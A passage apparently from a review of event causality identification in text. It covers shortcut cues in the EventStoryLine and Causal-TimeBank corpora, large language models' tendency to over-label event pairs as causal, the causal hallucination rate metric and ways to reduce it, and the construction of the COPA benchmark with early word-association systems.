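Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar also trained a simple classifier that uses only word counts to decide whether a sentence states or denies any cause. It scored an F1 of 0.79, only slightly above the 0.76 that always answering "causal" would score on the same sentences. BERT scored 0.87. On this corpus at least, individual words alone help little with the task.

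### Distance between the events

Writers often put a cause and its effect close together, and annotation rules can strengthen the pattern. Nearly all of Causal-TimeBank's causal links lie within a single sentence. In EventStoryLine, Gao and colleagues found causal links in 23% of event pairs in the same sentence and 8% of pairs in different sentences.

Distance alone therefore helps predict which pairs are labelled causal. On all of EventStoryLine's pairs together, a program that calls a pair causal whenever both events are in the same sentence would have an F1 of 26%, compared with 19% for one that always answers "causal". Researchers mostly avoid rewarding this rule by scoring same-sentence and cross-sentence pairs separately, but a model could still gain by preferring closer pairs within each group.

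The evidence that neural models use distance is weaker than the evidence for the other cues. Hu and colleagues' system improved when it used the shortest path between two events in a network of who did what to whom. Events that are close together in a sentence can be far apart in that network, so the improvement is weak evidence that models use distance in words.

### Recurring event words and copied links

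EventStoryLine has about 12 articles on each topic. Reports of earthquakes tend to contain "earthquake" and "killed", and the expert annotators usually linked the two words. A model that has memorized this pair can label many sentences correctly without interpreting the events they describe.

The shortcut fails when a sentence mentions two disasters. *Enhancing Event Causality Identification with Counterfactual Reasoning* (Mu and Li, 2023) gives an example from the corpus in which an earthquake in the Indonesian province of Aceh caused panic "in a region devastated by the quake-triggered tsunami of 2004". The pair "earthquake" and "tsunami" is usually causal in the training data, but this tsunami came years before the earthquake, so the gold label is "not causal". BERT gave a 97.9% probability that the pair was causal, and its attention was mostly on "earthquake", "spark", "quake" and "tsunami".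 Crowd workers had made much the same mistake on a similar sentence.

World knowledge about earthquakes is legitimate evidence in EventStoryLine, as causal signals are in Causal-TimeBank. EventStoryLine's annotators linked "earthquake" to "collapsed" although nothing in the text connects them, and a model can hardly do the same without knowing that earthquakes can make buildings collapse. The Aceh sentence is a problem because BERT seems to have applied this knowledge to the wrong earthquake.

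Copying a causal link to every mention of its events gives more weight to relations between frequently mentioned events. If an article mentions a shooting three times, a trial twice and an arrest once, and an annotator links both the shooting and the arrest to the trial, copying turns the first relation into six links and the second into two. A model that finds only the first relation gets 75% recall on the copied links, although it found half of the relations the annotator marked.

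A model can exploit this by favouring events with many mentions, as Gao and colleagues designed their solver to do. But favouring a report's main event would make sense even without copying.

### Hiding the event words

Hiding the event words can show how much a model depends on them. In 2020, Liu and colleagues did this for one of the two copies of BERT in their system, replacing both event words with a placeholder. "The earthquake generates a tsunami" became "The [placeholder] generates a [placeholder]". The model could then learn a pattern that also fits "The traffic congestion generates environmental pollution".

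Liu and colleagues trained this copy on the usual task of deciding whether the hidden events were causally related. They also trained it to compare two sentences with hidden events and give them similar internal representations if both were causal.

| Model | F1 on EventStoryLine | F1 on Causal-TimeBank |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "causal" | 36.6% | 8.0% |
| BERT, all words visible | 38.2% | 34.9% |
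| BERT with facts about the events | 41.8% | 41.3% |
| BERT with event words hidden | 43.9% | 38.8% |
| Full system | 50.1% | 44.1% |

Hiding the events improved on plain BERT for both corpora, mainly by raising recall. Plain BERT was probably memorizing event words that didn't help with new articles, although the second training task may also explain some of the gain. The model with hidden events beat always answering "causal" by only 7 points on EventStoryLine, but by 31 points on Causal-TimeBank, where a larger margin is expected because the wording decides the label.

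The two halves of the system often labeled different pairs as causal. In one test round, 685 pairs were labeled causal only by the half that was given the event words and facts about them, 655 only by the half with the event words hidden, and 382 by both. In a sentence about a man who confessed to killing a woman "who died", the first half found the link between "killing" and "died" and the second missed it. The second half did better on a sentence about a gang member "convicted Tuesday for claiming the life of" a mother, where the word "for" marks the relation.

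The half with hidden events also carried over to a different kind of data. After training on EventStoryLine, it scored 68.5% on causal relations from FrameNet, a database of sentences annotated for meaning, while the half with visible events scored 22.0%. Facts about single events were of little use because FrameNet's causal relations can link any phrases in a sentence.

Later researchers have hidden words for other purposes. *Advancing Event Causality Identification via Heuristic Semantic Dependency Inquiry Network* (2024) describes a system that hides one of the two events at random, has a language model fill the gap from the context, and uses the model's word to help decide whether the relation is causal. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) includes a prompt that does the opposite, instructing a language model to keep both events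 and the causal relation but remove wording such as "cause" and "lead to".

### Events that were absent from training

Researchers can also test a model on event words it hasn't trained on without changing the sentences. Liu and colleagues trained systems on one EventStoryLine topic and tested them on others, which they chose by the share of event words in common with the training topic. The table shows the range of F1 over three pairs of topics at each level of overlap.

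| System | No shared events | 0.1% to 2.8% shared | 12% to 27% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' system | 2.8% on one pair, no score on two | 4.5% to 17.1% | 19.4% to 32.2% |
| Event words hidden | 10.3% to 29.7% | 20.7% to 38.4% | 42.7% to 44.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' full system | 19.5% to 44.7% | 28.6% to 44.5% | 45.1% to 49.0% |

The performance of Gao and colleagues' system nearly collapsed when the topics had no events in common. The model that had the two events hidden also did much worse. The rest of the sentence was still visible, including any other events, and that vocabulary changes with the topic too, so hiding two words doesn't remove everything a model can memorize about a story.

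In a second test, Liu and colleagues trained on a random third of the articles and grouped the remaining event pairs by whether both, one or neither of their event words appeared in the training articles. Gao and colleagues' system scored only 11.3% on pairs where both words were new. The half of Liu and colleagues' model that hid the events outscored the half that used facts on pairs with at least one new word.

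Mu and Li repeated this design in 2023 with plain BERT and with a method for reducing its reliance on cues. Their method makes three predictions for each pair: one from the whole sentence, one from the sentence without the two events, and one from the two events alone. It then computes

$$P_{\text{whole}} - \alpha P_{\text{context}} - \beta P_{\text{events}}$$

for each answer and picks the answer with the higher result. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much to subtract. If "earthquake" and "tsunami" are enough by themselves to make the model answer "causal", the whole sentence has to provide further evidence before that answer wins.

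| Model | Both words in training | One word new | Both words new |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.3% | 51.4% | 40.6% |
| BERT with cues subtracted | 70.9% | 52.2% | 44.4% |
| The same, with background knowledge | 73.6% | 52.3% | 44.6% |

BERT's F1 fell almost 33 points between familiar and new words, but not all of that drop comes from memorized pairs. Mu and Li chose the training articles at random, so the familiar group probably includes many reports of stories already seen in training. The share of causal pairs may also differ between the groups, which changes F1 by itself. Still, BERT's 40.6% on new words is not far above the score of about 37% from always answering "causal" on the corpus's same-sentence pairs.

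Subtracting the cues recovered about 4 of the 33 lost points and lowered the score on familiar words by 2. With the usual splits, it raised BERT's F1 from 50.9% to 53.4% on EventStoryLine and from 50.1% to 53.5% on Causal-TimeBank. Mu and Li concluded that context words mislead models more than event pairs do, because scores fell further when they stopped subtracting the context prediction. The difference was only 0.2 points on EventStoryLine and 0.8 on Causal-TimeBank, which is too small to rank the two cues with much confidence.

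The method can't separate misleading cues from good evidence. The pair "killing" and "died" pushes the events-only prediction towards "causal", as does the pair "earthquake" and "tsunami", and the formula subtracts both effects.

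## How large language models do at identifying causes in text

By far the most common mistake prompted models make on these corpora is answering "causal" too often, which researchers call *causal hallucination*. Some of the answers counted as hallucinations may be correct, because the annotators also left valid links unmarked.

### ChatGPT in 2023

*Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2023; a different Gao from the one who built the document-wide solver in 2019) reports an early broad test of four OpenAI models, run in March and April 2023: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4. All four have long since been superseded. OpenAI made text-davinci-003 by training text-davinci-002 further on human feedback, and gpt-3.5-turbo by adding training on conversations.

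Each prompt gave the model a sentence and a question about two words in it. In one sentence, a woman suspended from her job at a Kraft Foods plant came back with a gun, killed two colleagues and injured a third. The question was whether there is "a causal relationship" between "suspended" and "injuring", and the gold label is yes. The prompts included no worked examples and none of the annotators' rules.

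Gao and colleagues tested models on EventStoryLine, Causal-TimeBank and MAVEN-ERE, a large Wikipedia corpus. They tested gpt-4 on a sample of 1,000 questions from each. The table shows the percentage of causal and non-causal pairs that each model labelled correctly, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa for comparison.

| Model | EventStoryLine: causal | non-causal | Causal-TimeBank: causal | non-causal | MAVEN-ERE: causal | non-causal |
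|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 43.1 | 75.2 | 41.9 | 92.9 | 21.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 74.4 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 71.9 | 75.1 | 53.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 80.2 | 54.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 | 85.8 | 28.5 |
| gpt-4 | 94.7 | 41.4 | 97.4 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 33.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 63.8 | 82.8 | 62.3 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 87.1 |

GPT-4 found nearly all of the annotated causal links, but it labeled about three in five non-causal pairs as causal. Its F1 was 42.2% on EventStoryLine and 11.5% on Causal-TimeBank, where non-causal pairs outnumber causal ones by about 25 to 1. RoBERTa's F1 scores were 50.8% and 48.2%, respectively. It erred toward calling pairs non-causal, as one would expect of a model trained on mostly non-causal pairs.

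Gpt-3.5-turbo's F1 on EventStoryLine fell from 41.0% to between 7.4% and 12.0% when it was asked to list causes instead of answering yes or no. The scores were this low even though Gao and colleagues accepted any answer that shared a word with the gold cause and a word with the gold effect. An open question requires the model to identify the events as well as connect them, and to choose the same events as the annotators.

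### How the prompt changed the answers

Gao and colleagues then varied the prompt for text-davinci-003 on EventStoryLine.

| Prompt | Causal pairs correct | Non-causal pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Question worded with "lead to" | 88.3% | 46.5% |
| Question worded with "result in" | 83.3% | 59.5% |
| Question restricted to "one-step" causes | 44.4% | 91.7% |
| Counterfactual question | 98.5% | 0.8% |
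| 1 causal and 2 non-causal examples | 92.4% | 35.3% |
| 2 causal and 4 non-causal examples | 98.4% | 18.2% |
| 4 causal and 48 non-causal examples | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 32.8% | 42.4% |
| 4 causal and 2 non-causal examples, with reasoning | 97.1% | 41.1% |
| 4 causal and 8 non-causal examples, with reasoning | 76.8% | 62.4% |

The choice between "lead to" and "result in", which mean nearly the same thing to a person, changed accuracy on non-causal pairs by 13 points. The counterfactual prompt made the model label almost everything causal. This prompt draws on Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which one asks what would have happened without the cause.

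A few worked examples strengthened the model's bias towards causal answers, even when most of the examples were non-causal. Gao and colleagues suggest that examples bring out a model's existing strengths, in this case recognising causal pairs. With 48 non-causal examples, the model's accuracy rose 9 points on non-causal pairs and fell 3 points on causal ones. They compare this to robbing Peter to pay Paul, which seems a little harsh, since the average of the two accuracies rose from 71% to 74%.

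Most of the other prompts reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The "one-step" wording, for example, gained 24 points on non-causal pairs and lost 30 on causal ones. Such prompts change how likely the model is to answer yes, but don't make it better at distinguishing causal from non-causal pairs.

When told to think step by step without an example, the model scored below 50% on both causal and non-causal pairs. Gao and colleagues attribute this to poor reasoning. They found that when the prompt included written-out examples, the model reasoned worse about non-causal pairs than about causal ones, so the added steps mostly helped it produce arguments for a causal link.

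The models also did better on explicit causal relations than on implicit ones. Their F1 fell when sentences contained more events and when the two events were further apart. They also answered "non-causal" more often at longer distances. Some of the drop in F1 may only reflect a smaller share of causal pairs at longer distances.

### Why models might favour "causal"

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. One is reporting bias in the training text. Writers often say that one event caused another but rarely say that two events were unrelated, so a model sees many descriptions of causal pairs and very few of non-causal ones.

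The other is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Gao and colleagues could not inspect OpenAI's data, so they applied the method to FLAN-T5-Large, an open model, using a public dataset from Anthropic. The model's accuracy on EventStoryLine's non-causal pairs fell from 18.6% to 1.5%. In the dataset's preferred answers, "yes" is about twice as common as "no", and only about a tenth of the "why" questions contain the word "not".

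The paper's main results fit badly with the explanation that RLHF biases models towards answering "yes" when asked whether one event caused another. Text-davinci-003, which is text-davinci-002 with RLHF, did much better on non-causal pairs in all three corpora, improving from 43% to 68% on EventStoryLine and from 21% to 54% on MAVEN-ERE. The bias grew in the later gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4, but OpenAI disclosed too little about those models for outsiders to say why. RLHF can probably push a model towards "yes" if the feedback data lean that way, but it doesn't always do so.

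Zhao, Yan and Hu conclude in their September 2026 survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, that the causes of causal hallucination remain "insufficiently studied".

### The causal hallucination rate

In April 2026 Zhao and Yan proposed a measure of the bias, the *causal hallucination rate*:

$$\text{CHR} = \text{Acc}_{\text{causal}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{non-causal}}$$

The rate is the model's accuracy on causal pairs minus its accuracy on non-causal pairs, in percentage points. A model that always answers "causal" scores 100, and one that always answers "not causal" scores −100. A perfect model scores 0, but so does one that answers by tossing a coin. Because the rate measures bias toward one answer, it should be reported with a measure of ability, such as mean accuracy.

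Accuracy on causal pairs is the mean accuracy plus half the rate, and accuracy on non-causal pairs is the mean accuracy minus half the rate. The table uses these formulas to compare the 2023 and 2026 results on EventStoryLine's same-sentence pairs. The first three rows come from Gao and colleagues and the rest from Zhao and Yan. Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Causal pairs correct | Non-causal pairs correct | Causal hallucination rate | Mean accuracy |
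|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, prompted | 74.4% | 67.7% | 6.7 | 71.1% |
| gpt-4, prompted | 94.7% | 41.4% | 53.3 | 68.1% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 63.8% | 82.8% | −19.0 | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, prompted | 88.9% | 28.6% | 60.3 | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 94.7% | 11.2% | 83.5 | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on yes/no labels | 90.1% | 23.4% | 66.7 | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on reasoning | 69.1% | 62.9% | 6.3 | 66.0% |

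Zhao and Yan report a mean accuracy of 51.4% for GPT-4, but the mean of 94.7 and 41.4 is 68.1. Their figure matches the plain accuracy over all pairs that Gao and colleagues report for the model.

### Training on written-out reasoning

Zhao and Yan wanted to fix the bias toward calling pairs causal in very small models, which are cheap to run and show it most strongly. When prompted, Qwen2.5-1.5B called 89% of non-causal pairs causal, barely distinguishing them from causal ones.

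The corpora supply only yes/no labels, so Zhao and Yan had to produce the reasoning themselves.

1. A very large reasoning model, Qwen3-235B, wrote two worked examples, one for a causal pair and one for a non-causal pair.
2. Llama3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, followed these examples and wrote out its reasoning for the training pairs. Zhao and Yan kept only the reasoning that ended in the gold label.
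3. The small model rewrote each of these texts in its own words, which made them more like what it would produce itself. If a rewritten version reached the wrong answer, Zhao and Yan kept the original.
4. They fine-tuned the small model on the result.

The causal hallucination rate fell by 77 points, from 83.54 to 6.26, while mean accuracy rose by 13, from 52.97% to 66.00%. The rate changed more because the model's accuracy rose by 52 points on non-causal pairs and fell by 26 on causal ones. Both changes lower the rate, but they partly cancel in the mean.

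The training removed most of the bias and added a moderate amount of ability. The small model's rate was about the same as text-davinci-003's, and its mean accuracy was somewhat below that of text-davinci-003 and gpt-4, neither of which was trained on the corpus. That is a respectable result for a model of its size, but a rate near zero does not mean the task is solved.

The reasoning itself seems to matter, because training on the labels alone lowered the rate only to 66.7. In a smaller experiment on four test topics, reasoning texts averaging 242 tokens (words or pieces of words) lowered it to about 60, and texts averaging 482 tokens lowered it to about 31. Rewriting the longer texts lowered it further, to about 24. Zhao and Yan attribute this to fuller explanations of the passage and more intermediate steps.

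In one example, a lawyer argued that the actress Lindsay Lohan should be allowed to stay at a clinic until a judge approved her placement. Before training, the model inferred that the argument caused the approval. After training, it identified the approval as a separate future event that the argument had not been shown to cause.

The improvement carried over to other data. After training on EventStoryLine alone, the model's rate on MAVEN-ERE fell from 84.7 to 11.1 and its mean accuracy rose from 52.5% to 64.9%. On EventStoryLine's cross-sentence pairs, which were also new to it, mean accuracy rose from 59.8% to 69.9%. Zhao and Yan also added a false hint to each question, such as saying there was no causal relation when the gold label was causal. Mean accuracy dropped by only 3 points, so the model wasn't just following the hints.

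### Better prompts

Other researchers have changed how they question the model without changing the model itself. The table shows scores for two such methods on EventStoryLine, for pairs of events in the same sentence. The DeepSeek rows are averages over random samples of the corpus, and the other rows come from a different test set, so only rows for the same model are comparable.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
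|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Simple question | 36.6% | 62.3% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Six sub-questions | 47.1% | 74.7% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Step-by-step reasoning | 22.7% | 90.0% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Six sub-questions | 37.5% | 75.5% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Simple question | 28.4% | 82.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Retrieved examples | 48.3% | 51.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Simple question | 24.0% | 80.8% | 37.0% |
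| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Retrieved examples | 36.5% | 59.3% | 45.2% |

The six sub-questions come from *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (June 2025), which describes a method called MEFA. Three of them follow from a definition of causation:

- Which event came first?
- Was one event necessary for the other?
- Was it enough to bring the other about?

The model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Three supporting questions ask how strongly the events depend on each other, whether the sentence contains causal wording, and whether the two words refer to the same event. MEFA combines the answers into one score for "A caused B" and another for "B caused A". It reports a link if the higher score passes a threshold.

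Combining probabilities works better than requiring every answer to agree. Under the stricter rule, DeepSeek-V3's recall fell to 48.4% and its F1 to 44.8%, because one wrong answer was enough to lose a link. Removing the question about dependence lowered precision the most, apparently because models tend not to label a dependence "strong", so the question filters out many weak links.

DeepSeek-R1, a *reasoning model* trained to work through a problem at length before answering, still proposed too many links. It found 90% of the gold links, but fewer than one in four of the links it proposed matched the gold labels.

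SERE, the retrieval method Hao and colleagues published in May 2026, searches the labelled data for one causal and one non-causal example that resemble each question. It judges similarity by the chain of everyday facts connecting the two events in ConceptNet, the grammar of the text, and the causal pattern, such as a direct link or a chain through a third event. Word similarity alone can mislead, because two sentences about rain and roads may have opposite labels.

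Adding well-matched examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 on EventStoryLine from 42.3% to 49.9%. Two randomly chosen examples raised it to 46.6%, so matching accounts for a little under half of the gain. Gao and colleagues found that random examples did not help the older models they tested.

Recall fell from 83% to 52% at the same time. If about 18% of Hao and colleagues' test pairs were causal, as in Gao and colleagues' test, accuracy on non-causal pairs rose from roughly 55% to 88%, and the average of recall and this accuracy hardly changed. Like the "one-step" wording, the examples may mostly have made the model more cautious. Hao and colleagues describe the method as conservative, which is useful for someone who needs to avoid false links.

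MRBalance tries another remedy, debate, in which several copies of a model take on assigned roles and argue over whether a causal link exists. Zhao and Yan reran this method and Dr. ECI, the step-by-step method from the section on scoring, with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. Debate left the rate almost unchanged at 82.5. (The mean accuracy they report beside it, 59.1%, can't be right, since the two figures together imply more than 100% accuracy on causal pairs.) Methods that split a question into parts, as Dr. ECI does, only work if the model can answer the parts, and here Dr. ECI produced a rate of 100, which means the model answered "causal" every time.

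### The most recent results

The latest scores available on these corpora, from Hao and colleagues in May 2026, are for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both date from 2024. The newest model in Zhao and Yan's April comparison is Qwen3, from 2025. The September 2026 survey gives no scores for frontier models released in 2026, so the bias described here was found in models at least a year old, and newer models may well have less of it. Among the weaknesses the survey lists is testing only GPT models or a small set of others.

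The bias may not be universal. According to the survey, some Qwen models show the opposite fault, "causal neglect", in which the model says the text gives too little information when it gives enough. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found this by testing models on whole documents in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*. But Qwen3-30B-A3B had a rate of 60 on single sentences in Zhao and Yan's test, so the direction of the error may depend on the model version and the length of the text.

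### Is "hallucination" the right word?

When a model answers "causal" for a pair whose gold label is non-causal, it has hallucinated, or made something up, only if the label is correct, and sometimes it isn't.

The MEFA paper presents four examples chosen to show the method's strengths, and at least two have doubtful gold labels. In one, a tender offer "will be followed by the sale" of a company's assets. The gold label is non-causal, and four of the six methods compared were marked wrong for linking the offer to the sale. Yet Causal-TimeBank's annotators marked seven links as causal when the only signal was the verb "follow". In another example, a warehouse's remains "smolder" after a "fire", and the gold label makes the smoldering the cause of the fire. Two methods answered that the fire caused the smoldering and lost credit for the wrong direction, while MEFA earned full credit for matching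 the label.

Gao and colleagues give a similar example from e-CARE, a large set of COPA-style two-choice questions. The first event is that a teacher wants students to think spontaneously, and the second is that certain processes are adopted "to achieve that". The pair is labeled as having no causal relation. ChatGPT answered that there was one, which is surely the more natural reading.

Caselli and Inel's crowd study allows a rough estimate of how many of the errors on EventStoryLine could be of this kind. The experts had left 6,238 pairs unmarked, and the crowd found about 700 valid links among them, or 11%. If the crowd missed valid links among these pairs as often as it missed the links the experts had marked, the true number would be nearer 1,200, or 19%.

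GPT-4 called 59% of the unmarked pairs causal. Even if it was right about every causal pair the annotators missed, it would still have been wrong on 49% to 53% of the remaining pairs. On these figures, missing labels make its bias toward calling pairs causal look somewhat worse than it is, but they account for only a small part of it.

The other evidence points the same way.

- *Causal-TimeBank against EventStoryLine.* Only Causal-TimeBank excludes implied causes by rule, so if unmarked valid links were the main problem, GPT-4 should have made many more of these errors there. Its error rates were 61% and 59%. The two corpora cover different news, so this is only suggestive.
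- *Changes of wording.* Text-davinci-003 was right on anywhere from 0.8% to 91.7% of the non-causal pairs depending on the prompt. The gold labels were the same throughout.
- *COPA as yes/no questions.* Gao and colleagues paired each COPA premise with each of its alternatives and asked whether the two were causally related. No annotator could have overlooked a link here, because the authors of the questions wrote the wrong alternatives to be the less plausible ones. GPT-4 called 61.5% of them causal.

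When GPT-4 had to choose between the two alternatives in COPA, it chose correctly 98.1% of the time, yet it still said "yes" to most of the unlikely ones when asked whether there was "a causal relationship". This looks more like a very loose reading of that phrase, which the prompt never defined, than like inventing facts. COPA's wrong alternatives are meant to be conceivable. For example, a hole in a sock could just possibly lead to a broken toe.

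Some model answers rely on invented details. Gao and colleagues had models write out their reasoning on EventStoryLine, then read 100 random errors from each of three models. In 45 of GPT-4's errors and 31 of text-davinci-003's, the model had added conditions that were absent from the sentence or contradicted it. In one case, a man shot three people at his former office and fled. The model argued that people flee from intimidating situations and that walking into the office was such a situation, so walking in caused him to flee. The same fluency makes these models good at explaining real causes. Gao and colleagues judged 85% of GPT-4's explanations for true causal pairs in e-CARE valid, compared with 89.5% of human-written ones.

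However, this error count doesn't measure how many of the gold labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues counted every mismatch with a gold label as a model error, and none of their error types covers incorrect labels.

A blind rereading would show whether the model's extra "yes" answers reflect bias or valid links that the original annotators missed. Annotators would judge a random mixture of unmarked pairs by the corpus's guidelines, without knowing which ones the model had called causal. Valid links would be much more common among those pairs than among the rest if the model were finding missed links, and about equally common if it were only biased. Caselli and Inel's spot checks had no such comparison group.

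Researchers could also test a model on texts where annotators judged every example labeled non-causal, as in the Causal News Corpus or the small set of articles that Eirew and colleagues annotated in full. They could also easily ask a model about the same pair of events twice, once whether the events are causally related and once whether they are unrelated. Answering "yes" both times would show a bias toward agreeing with the question.

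## How COPA was built and how its scores rose

COPA makes a model choose between two alternatives, so a model can't raise its score by answering "causal" too often. In 2012 the best programs scored about 65%, and the test's designers doubted that text alone could supply the knowledge to do much better. By 2023, GPT-4 had an almost perfect score.

### Writing 1,000 questions

Roemmele, Bejan and Gordon took COPA's topics from randomly selected personal stories on blogs and randomly selected subject headings in a Library of Congress thesaurus for cataloguing pictures. The thesaurus presumably brought in subjects that bloggers seldom mention. Both sources are listed in *UTDHLT* (Goodwin, Rink and colleagues, 2012), which describes two systems built to answer the questions.

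Roemmele and Gordon (2024), in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, explain how an author turned a topic into a question.

1. Write two events, one of which clearly causes the other.
2. Make one of them the premise and the other the right alternative. If the premise is the cause, the question is what happened as a result. If it is the effect, the question is what caused it. Half of the 1,000 questions are of each kind.
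3. Write a wrong alternative that is related to the premise in meaning or time but has no obvious causal connection to it.

| | Cause question | Effect question |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The man fell unconscious. | The man lost his balance on the ladder. |
| Right alternative | The assailant struck the man on the head. | He fell off the ladder. |
| Wrong alternative | The assailant took the man's wallet. | He climbed up the ladder. |

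The wrong alternative is the hardest part to write. Taking a wallet belongs to the same mugging as the blow to the head, and "He climbed up the ladder" repeats a word from the premise. A program that only checks which words tend to occur together should therefore score both alternatives highly. Goodwin and colleagues note that COPA was meant to impede "purely associative methods".

Some of the questions that language models wrote for Roemmele and Gordon's 2024 study failed this standard. One had the premise "We opened the envelope", with "We found $1,000 inside" as the better result and "We found nothing" as the worse, but opening an envelope doesn't make either result more likely than the other. Another had the premise that a woman "was fired for showing up late", with "She arrived late for work" as the cause, which the premise already stated.

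Two judges then answered all 1,000 original questions, with a kappa of 0.965. The authors replaced 26 questions with new ones on which both judges agreed. The judges probably didn't disagree on all 26. With two alternatives in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so 26 disagreements in 1,000 would give a kappa of 0.948. Both judges also had to choose the author's intended answer, so in a few cases they may have agreed with each other but not with the author.

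The replacements help explain why people do so well on COPA. Gordon and colleagues put human accuracy at 99%, but COPA's creators had already removed the questions people found debatable.

Finally, Gordon and colleagues shuffled the questions and split them into 500 for development and 500 for testing, with no training set. They wanted competitors to find a source of everyday causal knowledge and a way to apply it, which a better learning algorithm alone would not provide.

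### Choosing by word association

Most early systems looked for that knowledge in *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), a measure of how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log_2 \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the probabilities that each word appears in a short stretch of text, called a window, and $p(x, y)$ is the probability that both do. PMI is 0 if the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and it rises by 1 each time that rate doubles. (Another base for the logarithm would change only the scale.)

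In COPA, the premise "I knocked on my neighbor's door" has the right result "My neighbor invited me in" and the wrong result "My neighbor left her house". In an invented corpus of a million windows, "knock" appears in 1,000 and "invite" in 2,000. By chance, the two words should share 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 windows. If they share 16, eight times as many, their PMI is log₂ 8 = 3.

| Word in premise | Word in alternative | Shared windows expected | Shared windows found | PMI |
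|---|---|---|---|---|
| knock | invite (right) | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| door | invite (right) | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| knock | leave (wrong) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| knock | house (wrong) | 15 | 60 | 2 |
| door | leave (wrong) | 200 | 400 | 1 |
| door | house (wrong) | 150 | 1,200 | 3 |

The program averages the values for each alternative, leaving out "neighbor" because it appears in all three sentences. The right alternative gets (3 + 1) / 2 = 2.0 and the wrong one gets (0 + 2 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 1.5, so the program picks correctly. If "knock" and "invite" had shared only 4 windows, the right alternative would have scored 1.0 and the program would have picked the wrong one.

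The trouble is that "door" and "house" occur together because houses have doors. *Commonsense Causal Reasoning between Short Texts* (Luo, Sha and colleagues, 2016) uses this same question to show how such pairs can mislead a program.

Goodwin and colleagues measured PMI between two-word expressions and kept only the highest value for each alternative. For the premise "The girl wanted to wear earrings", the highest value for getting her ears pierced was −10.9, between "wear earrings" and "pierced ears". The highest value for getting a tattoo was −12.8, so the program chose the piercing. The values are negative because of how the researchers counted, and only the comparison matters. The invented example would be a tie under this rule.

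Their second system also used the order in which events tend to happen, a search of news articles for 24 grammatical patterns that express causation, and a check on whether the premise and the alternative were both positive or both negative. The patterns linked "won" to "rich" 15 times and to "owed" 5 times, which was enough for the system to choose "rich" in a question about a man who won the lottery.

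### Five systems that could not be ranked

Gordon and colleagues compared Goodwin's two systems, the only ones submitted to the 2012 competition, with three earlier systems. *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories* (Gordon, Bejan and Sagae, 2011) describes the two earlier systems that used blog stories.

| System | Source of word statistics | Accuracy | Right out of 500 |
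|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | Project Gutenberg books, 16 GB | 58.8% | 294 |
| PMI between two-word expressions | 8.4 million news documents | 61.8% | 309 |
| The same, with three other features | 8.4 million news documents | 63.4% | 317 |
| PMI | Nearly 1 million blog stories, 1.9 GB | 65.2% | 326 |
| PMI | 10.4 million blog stories, 37 GB | 65.4% | 327 |
| Random guessing | None | 50% | 250 |
| People | None | 99% | 495 |

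A test with 500 questions can't rank systems this close together. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{500}} \approx 0.021$$

The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 4 points either way, so a system that scored 65% might get from 61% to 69% on another set of similar questions. The margin on the difference between two systems is about 6 points if their mistakes are unrelated. Only the gaps between the books and the two story collections, 6.4 and 6.6 points, are slightly larger than that.

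The COPA release already included a significance test to address this problem. The program randomly swaps two systems' answers thousands of times and counts how often the difference in score is at least as large as the actual difference. On this test, Goodwin's two systems did not differ significantly from each other or from the story-based systems.

The scores are weak evidence that the kind of text mattered more than the amount. Using a collection of stories ten times larger produced only one more correct answer. Gordon and colleagues thought stories worked best because their content is closer to COPA's questions than news is. This is unsurprising, since some of COPA's topics came from blog stories, apparently from the same collection.

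Gordon and colleagues found the results "somewhat discouraging". They wrote that simple correlations between nearby words were certainly not enough, and doubted that programs could readily get the necessary information from large text corpora. They thought even a perfect list of the causal relations in an enormous collection of stories was unlikely to bring a program to human level. They expected progress to come from automated reasoning, with programs that would treat a premise as a new situation and imagine its possible causes and effects.

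They were right about nearby words, but their doubts about text have held up less well, because the models that now score near 98% on COPA learned mostly from text.

### Counting only causal wording

Luo and colleagues improved on earlier scores in 2016 by counting only word pairs linked by a causal expression. They searched 1.6 billion web pages for 53 such expressions, including "A leads to B" and "B because of A". From a sentence saying that a storm caused damage, they recorded "storm" as a cause and "damage" as an effect. They called the resulting network of 62.7 million cause–effect pairs CausalNet.

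Their best measure of causal strength resembles PMI, but it counts a pair only when one word appears as the cause and the other as the effect, and it penalises common causes less. Plain PMI on the same web pages scored between 60.4% and 61.6%. The new measure scored 64.8% with ordinary word counts and 70.2% with causal counts, so most of the gain came from selecting causal wording.

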